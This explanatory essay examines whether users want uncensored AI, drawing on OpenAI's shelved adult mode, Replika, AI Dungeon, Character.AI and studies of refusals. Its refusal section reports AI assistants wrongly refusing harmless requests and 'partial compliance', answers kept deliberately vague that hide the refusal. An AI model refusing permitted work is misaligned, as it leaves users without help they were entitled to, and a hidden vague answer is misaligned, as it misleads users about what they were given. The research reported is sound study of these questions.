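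On 14 October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that the company would relax ChatGPT's restrictions. He wrote that OpenAI had imposed them out of concern for users' mental health, but that they had made ChatGPT less useful or enjoyable for many people without mental health problems. From December, ChatGPT would allow more, including erotica for adults who had verified their age.

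OpenAI delayed the launch to the first quarter of 2026, then delayed it again, and in March shelved the plan. Advisers, staff and investors had opposed it, and OpenAI's age-prediction system made mistakes. By September the project still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests, according to *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), an article in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica.

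Errors in age prediction are a serious problem for a service as large as ChatGPT. If 5 per cent of its 800 million weekly users were under 18 and the system misclassified one in ten of those as adults, it would let 4 million minors into the adult mode. (Both percentages are invented.) A stricter system would let in fewer minors but also shut out more adults.

The pressure on OpenAI over young users has grown since then. The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the company launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. In October the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. In November the company introduced new measures against child sexual abuse material. Although none of this concerns fiction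 for adults, it increases the legal risk of any adult mode that might admit children.

The announcement suggests that OpenAI believed many adults wanted more than ChatGPT would give them. That belief deserves some weight because the company can examine refused requests in far more detail than it publishes, but it is not proof. Altman presented the change as treating adults like adults, which is a reason to allow erotica whether or not many people want it. OpenAI may also have feared losing users to xAI's companions and Spicy Mode. Even if OpenAI was right to expect demand, it may not have known whether that demand already existed or would grow once the product was available.

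The cancellation is even weaker evidence about demand. OpenAI only had to conclude that the likely gain was smaller than the risk to children, its reputation and the rest of its business. Investors might reasonably oppose an adult mode that would sell well if it endangered the company's much larger existing sales.

### The test that a launch would have provided

An adult mode in ChatGPT would have been a much better release test than Grok or open-weight models. Users would have had the same app and an equally capable model, with nothing to install, so effort and quality would hardly have changed. Many had used ChatGPT with its restrictions for up to three years, while others had only just joined. If demand is fixed, both groups should eventually have used adult mode about equally.

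The launch could also have helped distinguish between the four explanations for the low share, if someone had measured use of other services at the same time.

| Why few people ask now | Adult use on ChatGPT after a launch | Role-play on other services |
|---|---|---|
| Few want it | Some early curiosity, then little use | Little change |
| They want it and go without | A quick rise to a steady level | Little change |
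| They get it elsewhere | A quick rise to a steady level | A fall of similar size |
| They have stopped wanting it | A slow rise, if any, as they get used to the option | Little change |

Something similar happened when OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT in March 2025. Use of images and other media jumped in April and then fell back, but stayed above its earlier level. It made up 2 per cent of messages in July 2024 and just over 7 per cent a year later. The comparison is imperfect because the image generator gave ChatGPT a new ability, whereas an adult mode would mainly have removed a restriction.

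Age checks would have made the results harder to interpret. Some adults would rather go without erotica than prove their age to the company that stores their conversations, and the system would have wrongly rejected others. Either could have caused low use in the first months. The long wait would also have affected use, since people who learned from Altman's post that such a mode was possible had several months to try a rival, including the weeks of Grok's surge.

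OpenAI could still run a smaller version of the test without opening the mode to everyone. It could offer the mode to a randomly chosen half of a group of adults who have already verified their age, then compare how the two halves use ChatGPT and other services over a year. The age check would no longer affect the result, because everyone in the trial would already have passed it. But people who volunteer proof of their age may be keener on adult content than most, so the trial would be better for testing whether demand grows with use than for estimating how many people want such content.

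## Replika and other companion apps that removed sexual content

Replika, an AI companion app, sold sexual conversations to subscribers until its makers withdrew them in February 2023. The withdrawal allows a displacement test on people who had already used the product, whereas people who download an uncensored model may only be curious about it. OpenAI's adult mode doesn't allow the same test, because the company shelved it before anyone could use it.

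### The removal and the partial return

Each Replika user creates a single companion, gives it a name and a face, and talks to it over months or years. Basic conversation is free. In 2023 a subscription cost $19.99 a month or $299.99 for life. Subscribers could make the companion a partner or spouse and exchange sexual messages with it in erotic role-play. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that Replika had 2.5 million active users and that about half were in a romantic relationship with their companion.

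On 3 February 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content in the app. It threatened a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide revenue. Luka, the company behind Replika, tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for users everywhere, without telling them. Companions that used to reciprocate sexual messages now replied with "let's change the subject". Users described heartbreak and sudden rejection, and Reddit moderators posted links to suicide-prevention hotlines.

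Seven weeks later Luka let anyone who had joined before 1 February go back to the earlier version. Vice's technology site Motherboard and Inquirer's *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users* both reported that this restored erotic role-play. Business Insider (2023) initially reported the same but issued a correction because Luka said it would not support erotic content. Most likely, existing users regained erotic role-play as part of the old version, and people who joined later never had it.

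### The study of Replika's users

De Freitas and colleagues collected the posts from January and February 2023 in every Reddit forum with "replika" in its name. The 12,793 posts came from 3,784 users. The researchers used two language models to sort the posts by tone and emotion, and compared posts from before and after Replika removed sexual content.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Posts a day | 93 | 374 |
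| Negative posts a day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts a day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts with a mental-health phrase, such as "I feel alone" | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning refunds | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

Negative posts rose from about 25 to 38 per cent of the total. The researchers made the same comparison for early 2022, when the negative share barely changed, and for another Replika update in June 2023, when it fell slightly. So neither the season nor updates in general can explain the rise. Two of them also read 100 posts that the model had labelled as sad. Only 65 clearly expressed sadness, but 60 connected it to changes in the companion and 40 to losing the companion altogether.

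The study is good evidence that the removal upset people, but weak evidence of how many. The 3,784 users equal about 0.15 per cent of Replika's active users, and forum members are probably more devoted than most users. The study also can't show who left, because it misses people who quietly cancelled and went to another app, and some who posted about refunds may have stayed.

The number of joyful posts also rose, but when the researchers read some, they found that many were ironic or nostalgic and others shared ways around the new filter. At least a few users had therefore stayed with the app and were trying to get the same content from it.

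### What the users were mourning

Before studying the removal, De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine that Replika and various other things no longer existed. Users rated how much they would expect to mourn each on a 100-point scale: 75 for a pet, 64 for Replika and 47 for a favourite brand. They expected losing a favourite app to disappoint them about as much as losing Replika, but they would mourn the app less. Users evidently valued Replika for more than its usefulness.

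The removal alone cannot show whether sex was what users missed. In a further experiment, 320 users of various companion apps imagined that their app had been updated. The researchers told some of them that the companion had turned cold and rejected their attempts to spend time together. This group rated its mourning at 51 out of 100, compared with 8 among people whose companion had not changed. When the company also offered a way back to the old version, the first group's rating fell to 39.

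The researchers think the offer helped because people no longer felt they had lost the original companion. Reactance could explain the result equally well, since the offer restores a freedom the company had taken away. But the participants only imagined the update, and people can misjudge how they would grieve.

Even improvements to a companion can upset users. In the last experiment, 302 users imagined one of two improvements or no change. Mourning scores were 14 for no change, 21 for a companion that understood language better, and 40 for one that had learned to talk to thousands more people at once and was in love with over 600 of them.

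That companion refuses nothing, but the participants minded sharing it. An uncensored model that had never talked with them wouldn't have solved that problem, so it would be a mistake to assume that everyone who grieved when Replika removed sexual content in February 2023 wanted one.

### AI Dungeon and NovelAI

The best-known case of users moving elsewhere came two years earlier and involved AI Dungeon, a game in which players type what their character does and a language model continues the story. Utah Business reports that the game had 100,000 players in its first week in late 2019 and more than a million six weeks later. Some players used it to write sexual fiction. A veteran player, quoted in a copy of a WIRED report in the AI Incident Database, said that when the game's storytelling improved, it also became more inventive with explicit themes.

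In April 2021 Latitude, the company that makes AI Dungeon, introduced a filter against sexual content involving minors. The game ran on OpenAI's models at the time, and OpenAI had changed its rules to prohibit such content. In AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, the company says it agreed with the change but had very little time. It could build its own filter quickly or adopt OpenAI's, which also blocked adult sex and fantasy violence. It launched what it calls a rushed solution. Vice reports that players soon found more of their stories being flagged and were furious to learn that moderators were reading them. The game's rating on Google Play, once as high as 4.8, fell to 2.6.

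NovelAI, a subscription service for writing fiction with a language model, opened that June. Players say most people moved there, to a similar service called HoloAI, or to KoboldAI, an open-source program that people can run at home. No published count confirms or contradicts this. AI Dungeon had more than 20,000 players a day, according to OpenAI's website, but Latitude declined to reveal how many of their adventures were sexual. NovelAI's later customer numbers don't show how many people switched, because many of those customers may never have played AI Dungeon.

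It is also unclear what the departing players wanted. A few may have wanted the prohibited content. Others had stories that the filter flagged by mistake, or did not want a stranger reading their erotica, whatever it contained. A more accurate filter and better privacy would have kept those players.

Latitude made one such correction in August. According to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*, requests that triggered OpenAI's filter would now go to Latitude's own models, which applied narrower rules, so that players could keep playing. Latitude has records of who came back that autumn, but no figures from them are public. Those figures would help to distinguish players who had left because of mistaken flags from those who had left because of privacy or the prohibition itself.

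### Character.AI's ban for under-18s

Character.AI lets people chat with more than 10 million user-created characters. After several lawsuits accused it of endangering children, it announced on 29 October 2025 that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reports that it first limited them to two hours a day, then reduced the limit further, and that it was introducing age checks. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* reports that the service had about 20 million monthly users, of whom about 10 per cent were under 18. The ban therefore affected roughly 2 million people, most of whom were unlikely to post about it.

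Character.AI's ban took away much more than sexual content, which the company had already restricted for teenagers. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' reliance on companion chatbots, quotes one account saying that many teens use the apps "for comfort, creativity, and getting through hard moments". Some users in the study wanted stronger protection for minors but thought an abrupt, total ban was harmful. Those who had relied on the chats to cope felt they were losing that support, and users asked for alternatives and time to adjust.

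False ages can completely hide displacement. Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, warned that users entered their own date of birth and could easily make one up. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) reports anecdotally that young people still get in. These descriptions may not reflect how well the new age checks work. If half of the teenagers opened new accounts as adults, Character.AI's records would show a million minors leaving and a million adults arriving. The company could look for this by counting accounts opened after the ban with a stated age of 18 or 19 and comparing their style and hours of use with those of the closed accounts.

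A count of all visits would not be precise enough to show whether teenagers left. In *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*, Jones cites an estimate of 184 million website visits a month as the ban began. A change in how often adults visited could easily hide the departure of a tenth of the users. Some teenagers may also have stayed for the stories and videos that Character.AI still allowed them, even though they had lost what they came for.

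### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed most ChatGPT users' access to GPT-4o. GPT-4o had never been an uncensored model, and the users who protested were attached to it and wanted its warmth back, rather than fewer refusals. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that users called the newer models "cold", "robotic" and "soulless".

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August. The posts came from only 381 accounts. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13 per cent described depending on it for work or other tasks, and 6 per cent did both. Many users were angry that they had lost the choice of model. Lai argues that this turned private grievances into a campaign for rights, but treats the link between lost choice and protest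 as an association.

OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option within days, then announced that it would remove the model from its developer API in February 2026. The campaign continued, and *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,400 posts by theme. Fifteen per cent were about people's experiences with GPT-4o, and about 10 per cent were about users' rights and AI governance. Even if a different person had written each post, the writers would make up less than one in ten thousand of ChatGPT's weekly users.

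*Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) reports that De Freitas and colleagues later studied the launch of GPT-5 alongside Replika's removal of sexual content, and that their results suggest users can experience a major change to a system as the loss of a relationship. The GPT-5 launch had mostly changed the model's personality. If both changes caused grief, then grief is a poor measure of how much Replika users wanted the sexual content.

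### Who left, who stayed and who returned

None of the companies has published how many users left after these withdrawals, how many stayed and adapted, or how many returned when a feature came back. Researchers have instead studied forum posts. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compiled 30 cases from February 2023 to May 2026 in which a platform altered or ended users' relationships with an AI. Only one case, Replika's removal of erotic role-play, involved the loss of a single feature. Five others narrowed what users could say or receive, and the rest included shutdowns, new models and limits on chat time.

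For 19 of the cases, Do and colleagues compared Reddit posts from the 90 days before the change with posts from the 14 days after it, using three unrelated forums to adjust for events that affected everyone. In a typical case, the odds of a post expressing anxiety rose by 10 per cent, of stress by 6 per cent and of suicidal thoughts by 11.5 per cent. These are relative increases, so if 2 posts in 100 had expressed suicidal thoughts before, about 2.2 would afterwards. The sample leans towards changes that people hated, because a case generally needed a documented negative reaction to be included.

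The rise in stress then shrank by about 0.4 per cent a day. At that rate it would have disappeared after roughly 15 days, just after the study ended. If demand is fixed, the unhappy users may have found another app and stopped complaining. But they may equally have grown used to the new version or given up on companion apps. As Do and colleagues say, two weeks is too short to distinguish these outcomes, and a forum also becomes calmer when its most distressed members leave.

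In *Technically Love*, Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi (2026) found 3,383 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2025 in which the writer described a romance with an AI. Over those years, the posts focused less on happy accounts of intimacy and more on platform governance, technical problems and real-world consequences. But people who complain about a platform may keep using it.

The clearest evidence of users moving to another service comes from the closure of Soulmate, a companion app whose owner gave about a week's notice. Jaime Banks, who studies communication, collected written answers from 58 of its users. Many described the closure as a death, and many tried to recreate their companion on another service. According to Lai's summary of Banks's findings, people tended to try this if they thought of the companion as something portable, such as an idea or a set of data. Those who felt that it belonged to that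 one app mourned it as gone for good. But Soulmate's users had to go elsewhere or go without, whereas Replika's users could stay with a companion that retained details such as their birthday.

Some users stayed. The Annenberg School for Communication's *What is Real About Human-AI Relationships?* describes research by the scholar Rocha, who read several years of discussion on the Replika forum and found members working out how to guide their companions through software updates. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) found that people who blamed the platform for a change and thought it reversible could spend a long time trying to repair the companion. Replika's users did not know in February 2023 whether the change was permanent. Many who stayed may have been waiting for Replika to reverse it, which it later did for existing users.

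Switching is also unusually hard for users of companion apps. A rival app may offer the same explicit content for the same price, but it lacks the years of history a user shares with their companion. In Stigler and Becker's terms, the user has built up skill and history that make time with this companion more rewarding, and most of that is worthless anywhere else. Users who had paid $299.99 for a lifetime subscription had a further reason to stay. Low migration would therefore not prove that users had only a weak desire for sexual content.

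### A firm want or one that the product made

The argument that users had a firm preference rests on the effort they made. They asked for refunds, looked for ways around filters, rebuilt companions on unfamiliar services and, if the players' accounts are right, left AI Dungeon in large numbers for NovelAI. Three companies also backed down at least partly: Luka after seven weeks, Latitude after about four months and OpenAI after a few days. A company would have little reason to back down if its users were about to lose interest.

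The argument that supply created the demand rests partly on Replika's advertising. The Decoder reports that users said advertisements promising sexual or erotic content had lured them in, and that they collected the advertisements as proof. PC Gamer reports that Luka said it had never intended the app for erotic role-play, and that users disputed this. Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, said that only a small portion of people used it as an "adult toy". Shortly before the removal, some users had complained of sexual content they had not asked for, saying that companions they had found helpful had become "unbearably sexually aggressive".

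Others came to want it gradually. Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023), a republished Reuters report, describes a user named Butterworth who designed a companion called Lily Rose. They began as friends, progressed to romance and then sex, and eventually declared themselves married in the app. The relationship had lasted three years when she started to rebuff him.

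He may well have wanted a companion before he used the app, though, just as many people want to marry before they meet a particular spouse. Earlier research that De Freitas and colleagues cite describes typical Replika users as people with few friends offline, people going through hard times and people who wanted someone to talk to. That suggests that users had a general desire for company before they used the app, and that the app produced their specific attachment. The desire for erotic role-play could be part of either, and which one probably varies between users.

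It matters to a developer whether users arrived wanting sexual role-play or came to want it while using the app, even if both wants are equally strong. Refusing it from the start disappoints people who came for it. Withdrawing it later also hurts people who came for friendship and formed an attachment that included sex. Luka's eventual policy reflected this difference by giving existing users the old version and new users one without sexual role-play.

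### What users wanted before they joined

Surveys of existing users can't show whether people wanted romance before they joined or came to want it while using the product. That would take a record of what they wanted beforehand. Suppose 100 people join a companion app, 20 hoping for romance and 80 for friendship. A year later, 15 from each group remain, so half of the users now want romance although nobody has changed their mind. Replika's romantic half could have arisen this way, or from friendships that became romantic, as Butterworth's with Lily Rose did.

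A company could ask people what they are looking for before they see the app or its advertisements, then ask again every few months, including those who have stopped using it. It could also ask whether they already pay for erotica or use another companion. If most people who later missed erotic role-play had been looking for it at the start, that would considerably support the view that demand is fixed. Randomised trials of attachment to AI can show whether use strengthens a bond, but researchers usually choose the participants, whereas companion apps attract people who are looking for something.

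A company could run a further test with its advertisements by showing sexual ones to one randomly chosen group and ones about friendship to another, then comparing how many people in each group were using any service for sexual role-play a year later. The comparison would have to include people who never joined, because each advertisement would attract different people.

Luka may already have data from a small accidental experiment. People who joined Replika on the last two days of January 2023 or the first two days of February all arrived before erotic role-play was removed, and none knew that 1 February would become the cut-off for getting it back. In late March, only those who had joined in January could return to the old version. Neither group had had time to become attached before the removal. If many of the January group switched back at once, and more of the February group cancelled,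 people in both groups had probably wanted erotic role-play when they signed up. Little difference between the groups would suggest that the longing users expressed on Reddit had taken longer to develop.

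## Experiments on how users react to refusals

Replika's users lost a feature that many had paid for and grown attached to. Most people experience smaller refusals, in which an assistant declines one request and answers the next. They may object because they wanted the content, because the assistant lectured them or gave no reason, or because it mistook a harmless request for a harmful one. If uncensored models would be less attractive when other assistants kept the same rules but worded refusals better and made fewer mistakes, then part of the measured demand for uncensored models is demand for better refusals.

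### Votes in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where a user types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models, and picks the better one or declares a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these comparisons. He left out longer conversations, in which users might have rephrased a request or tried a jailbreak.

Pasch distinguished ethical refusals, which are based on harm, law or propriety, from technical refusals, which are based on the model's own limits, such as having no access to current prices. He also separated refusals from disclaimers, in which the model mentions one of these concerns but attempts the task anyway. He labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a classifier, which was right about 88 per cent of the time on answers not used in training. He then used it to sort the whole collection.

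| Type of answer | Share of all answers | Wins | Wins against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.2% | 36% | Not reported |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 4% |

In one way, these votes are better evidence of preference than download counts. Both answers are free and already on the screen, so price and effort hardly affect the choice. But people vote only after typing a request, and people who ask for something usually want it. Pasch also warns that Arena users may not represent the public. Some probably submit risky requests to see which model will comply, as jailbreakers do for fun, and would vote for the one that does.

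Comparing technical refusals with ethical ones gives a rough way to separate users' dislike of getting no answer from their dislike of being refused on moral grounds. Someone who asks for today's gold price and learns that the model can't look it up gets no answer, but nobody has judged the request. After adjusting for the models involved and for the length and relevance of the answers, Pasch estimated that a technical refusal lowers the chance of winning by 21 percentage points and an ethical refusal by 37. On that reading, a little over half of the penalty for an ethical refusal comes from getting no answer, and the other 16 points come from the moral grounds. The split is approximate because people may want what models refuse on ethical grounds more than they want the gold price.

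Users will accept a worse answer to avoid a refusal. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) used votes from the same site, by then called LMArena, to estimate how people weigh quality against the risk of a refusal. Proprietary models gave better answers but refused more often, which let weaker open models compete for risky requests. This supports the idea that poor quality limits the uptake of uncensored models. However, LMArena users can get the weaker model's answer without installing anything, so the estimates are weak evidence of how many people would go to the trouble of switching.

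### Preachy and unexplained refusals

In an early experiment on wording, *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024), about 105 participants found brief denials without a reason more frustrating than informative ones, and less useful, appropriate and relevant.

Giving a reason can cause a different problem if the reason is a lecture. In *'I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that'*, Zappavigna (2025) found that chatbots turning down unsafe requests tend to open with an apology but then make the exchange more serious. Pasch suggests that users may take an ethical refusal, unlike a technical one, as a judgement of their intentions. Among ethical refusals in his data, longer ones and those closer to the topic of the request won more often, and an increase of one standard deviation in length went with a gain of 9 points. Pasch did not measure tone, so the longer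 refusals may have done better because they offered an alternative rather than because they were more polite.

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested the wording of refusals in a larger experiment with 480 Americans. Each participant asked each of four chatbots two questions, one with a harmless motive that the researchers supplied and one with a harmful motive. For example, a participant might ask how to recover deleted messages, either to rescue a relative's family photos or to expose somebody's private conversations. In half of the design, the chatbots fully answered the questions with harmless motives and refused those with harmful ones, and in the other half they did the reverse.

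The chatbot refused in one of four ways: it declined flatly, declined with an explanation, declined and suggested something related, or gave a general answer without usable details, which the researchers call partial compliance. Participants then rated each response on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, frustration and ethical appropriateness.

Participants preferred full answers whatever motive they were supposed to have. They rated flat refusals worst. Partial compliance lowered positive ratings, such as satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again, less than half as much as flat refusals did. Explanations and suggestions fell in between.

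Partial compliance may have done this well partly because it hid the refusal. Zheng and colleagues define it as a response that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague, and that never mentions refusing. Participants rated it immediately and had no phone to repair. Someone who actually needed the messages would discover the vagueness when they tried to follow the advice, and might then be angrier than after an honest refusal. Testing a chatbot that gave the same general help but said what it was leaving out would show whether people liked the help or just hadn't noticed the refusal. In August 2025, OpenAI described a related approach called safe completions, which trains a model to give the most helpful answer its rules allow instead of simply choosing between answering and refusing.

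Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people a series of 18 exchanges with an AI system that never refused, refused occasionally or refused often. Some of the refusals came with a reason, such as conflicting information. The reasons made people more satisfied with occasional refusals but not with frequent ones. Every refusal concerned a lack of knowledge rather than ethics, so the study doesn't directly replicate Zheng and colleagues' experiment, but it suggests that good wording can't make up for refusing too often.

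### Harmless requests refused by mistake

Many refusals in Chatbot Arena may have been mistakes. Pasch took the requests that models had refused on ethical grounds and ran them through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags content such as violence, hate and illegal activity. The tool did not flag 1,859 of the 2,655 requests (70 per cent). These included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games.

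That share isn't an error rate, because the tool misses some harmful requests and a developer may have good reasons for a rule that the tool doesn't cover. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, so the figure can't be applied to current assistants. But even if only half of the unflagged requests were harmless, more than a third of the ethical refusals would have been mistakes.

Users seem slightly more tolerant of refusals when a request is plainly sensitive. When the tool had flagged the request, refusals won 11 per cent of comparisons and lost 43 per cent. When it had not, they won 7 per cent and lost 55 per cent. Pasch takes this as evidence that people accept justified refusals more readily. But some of the difference may arise because both models are more likely to refuse a flagged request, which leaves no full answer for a refusal to lose to. Comparing only the cases in which the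 other model answered would remove this problem.

Refusals won 15 per cent of comparisons when the request involved illegal activity but only 5 per cent when it was sexual. The figure for sexual requests comes from 42 refusals, about two of which won. That sample is far too small to establish that people object more to limits on erotica.

One finding by Zheng and colleagues seems to show the opposite. Participants with a harmful motive reacted worse to a refusal than those with a harmless one, although the chatbot was right to refuse them. But those participants were acting, and the researchers could not check how well they kept to their roles. All 20 questions in the experiment also looked innocent, including ones about how vaccines work and the benefits of a balanced diet. Refusing such questions seems absurd because the chatbot cannot know the motive. The experiment is therefore better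 evidence about refusals that look mistaken than about refusals of openly harmful requests.

### What a developer can improve under the same rules

| Complaint | What would answer it | Does it allow anything new? |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant withheld the content | A looser rule | Yes |
| The refusal was preachy or unexplained | Better wording, or help with the permitted part | No |
| The assistant mistook a harmless request for a harmful one | Better judgement | No, because the rule already allowed the request |

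An assistant can refuse fewer harmless requests by becoming more lenient or by judging requests better. Suppose it receives 1,000 borderline requests, of which 900 are harmless and 100 harmful, and refuses 210 of the harmless ones and 90 of the harmful ones, so that 70 per cent of its refusals are mistakes. If the developer makes it more lenient, it might refuse only 70 harmless requests but also answer 20 more harmful ones. With better judgement, it could make the same reduction in mistakes and still refuse 90 harmful requests.

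Bad refusals can persist for reasons unrelated to demand. Developers often use automated judges to score answers during training, and these judges rate refusals more highly than people do. In a second paper, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025), Pasch had two models judge the Arena comparisons. Ethical refusals won 31 per cent of the time with GPT-4o as the judge and 27 per cent with Meta's Llama 3, compared with 8 per cent among users. The models declared fewer ties, which raises their win rates in general, but their ratios of wins to losses were also higher, at 0.62 for GPT-4o and 0.46 for Llama, against 0.16 for users. Zheng and colleagues found that the scoring models used in training often ranked partial compliance last, although participants liked it best of the four refusals.

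These results don't show how many people would lose interest in uncensored models if refusals improved. A developer could find out by giving a random half of its users better-worded refusals, without changing its rules, and asking both halves some months later whether they had used an uncensored model. If fewer people in the half with better refusals had used one, the difference would measure how much of that use bad wording had caused. A similar trial could test the effect of a more accurate assistant. Neither trial would require the developer to answer harmful requests on purpose.

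### What people do after a refusal

Users who give a low rating don't necessarily leave. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) used old conversation logs to study what users did after a refusal. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses one request and answers a nearly identical one. If chance alone decides whether the model refuses, comparing users who were refused with users who got an answer works much like a randomised trial.

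Kireyev recorded whether each user sent another message after the model's first reply. Let Y(1) be that outcome if the model refuses, and Y(0) the outcome if it answers, with 1 for another message and 0 for none. The average effect on the conversations that the model refused is

τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | refused]

Nobody can observe Y(0), the outcome if the model had answered, for a refused conversation, so Kireyev estimated it from similar requests that the model had answered. The estimate would be wrong if the matching missed something that affected both whether the model refused and how the user behaved. For instance, a jailbreak phrase might make a refusal more likely and also be a sign that the user is unusually persistent.

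The data came from 15 models in two public collections, one of them a larger version of WildChat. Thirteen combinations of model and collection had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of these, a refusal reduced the share of users who wrote again by between 3 and 17 percentage points. The drop was largest for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The other six showed no clear effect, and for GPT-4.1 mini the estimate was close to zero. Kireyev concludes that the effect depends on the users as well as the model.

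People who write again have not necessarily accepted the refusal, because the measure counts any further message, including an argument, a jailbreak or the same request again. Kireyev thinks one estimate, for GPT-3.5, was positive because persistent users retried refused requests, though its range of uncertainty includes no effect. Those who stop may have given up, started a new conversation or gone to an uncensored model. The study doesn't follow anyone beyond a single conversation, so it can't be used to test for displacement.

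### Supporting a rule and disliking it

People who dislike refusals may still want the rules behind them. A Pew Research Center survey published in 2025 found that 58 per cent of American adults were more worried that their government would regulate AI too little than too much. But someone can want strict regulation of AI companies without wanting a chatbot to refuse them anything.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them. Compared with Anthropic's own list, the participants' rules focused more on what a chatbot should do than on what it should avoid. People can therefore support rules for chatbots without supporting every refusal.

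Someone can support a rule and vote against every refusal it produces without contradicting herself. Suppose a rule makes an assistant refuse a woman five times a year, and each refusal bothers her as much as losing two minutes, for a total of ten minutes a year. The same rule makes assistants refuse when strangers ask for sexualised pictures of her, and she would gladly give up an hour a year for that. She supports the rule, but in Chatbot Arena she would choose the answer over the refusal all five times.

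A user who supports a rule that assistants should refuse certain requests might still download an uncensored model, because her download doesn't stop other people's assistants from refusing. If everyone reasoned this way, many people would download these models even though everyone supported the rule. Votes and downloads show what people want for their own requests once they have decided to make them, but not which rules they would choose for everybody, including themselves.

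People can also be satisfied in the moment by something they wouldn't choose on reflection. Participants in Nahar and colleagues' study were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. Presumably few of them would choose an assistant that gives false answers over one that refuses when it can't answer correctly.

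Surveys can mislead in the opposite direction. Respondents who endorse a limit may be thinking of other people's requests, and saying yes doesn't inconvenience them. A better survey would describe specific requests and ask people to choose one assistant for themselves and one for a stranger who has their photograph. Respondents could then spend a month using the assistant they chose for themselves and answer again.

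Zheng and colleagues found tentative evidence that opinions about limits can change. What the chatbot had just done strongly predicted what participants considered ethically appropriate, even after the researchers accounted for the motive. They conclude that such judgements are not fixed and that the model's behaviour shapes them. However, participants gave all their ratings immediately after each response, and someone pleased with an answer may rate everything about it highly. The experiment did not test whether participants would apply the same standard to another chatbot the next day.

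Zheng and colleagues, like Nahar and colleagues, assigned responses at random but measured opinions of the chatbot rather than what participants went on to want, so neither study meets the exposure test. Nahar and colleagues' 18 exchanges allowed some frustration to build up, but they took place in one sitting. A person who uses an assistant every day might get used to its refusals, learn to avoid them or resent them more each month, and a single session can't show which. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of mental-health conversations, comes closer to how regular users experience refusals because it treats them as part of a continuing experience.

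## Trials of whether assistants change what users want

Several trials have randomly assigned people to different assistants or conversation topics and followed them for three or four weeks. These trials are the closest AI research has come to the exposure test, but they varied the assistant's warmth, its flattery or the topic, and none varied which requests the assistant refused.

### A month with a warm or a cold assistant

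The largest of these trials is by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They varied how far an assistant seeks a relationship with its user, for example by joking, expressing emotion, claiming experiences of its own or confiding in the user. Written instructions to act like a friend can fail when a user tells the assistant to stop, so the researchers altered the model's internal calculations instead. They trained a steering vector, v, on about 16,000 examples that paired a warm reply with a reserved one. As the model processes a conversation, they add a multiple of v to its internal state, h, at one layer:

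h′ = h + λv

At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. Positive values make it warmer and negative values make it colder. In a preliminary study, 297 people rated the replies steadily warmer as λ rose, with little loss of coherence.

The main trial recruited 2,028 British adults, matched to the census by age, sex and race. The researchers randomly assigned each person an assistant with one of five values of λ, from −1 to 1, that either remembered earlier conversations or did not. They also randomly assigned each person to discuss either emotional topics or government policy. Participants talked to the assistant for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 91 per cent of those who started reached the final session. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions roughly a month later.

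The table compares the groups with positive values of λ to those with negative values, on scales from 0 to 100.

| What participants rated | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the assistant was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (no clear difference) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Feeling that the assistant understood them | +10.3 |
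| Reliance on it | +2.7 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. Users of the warm versions had become slightly less engaged, and users of the cold versions more engaged. But people grew more attached. Their sadness at the end of the week rose by about 1.9 points a week on average, and rose faster with warmer versions, even though they felt less understood as the month went on.

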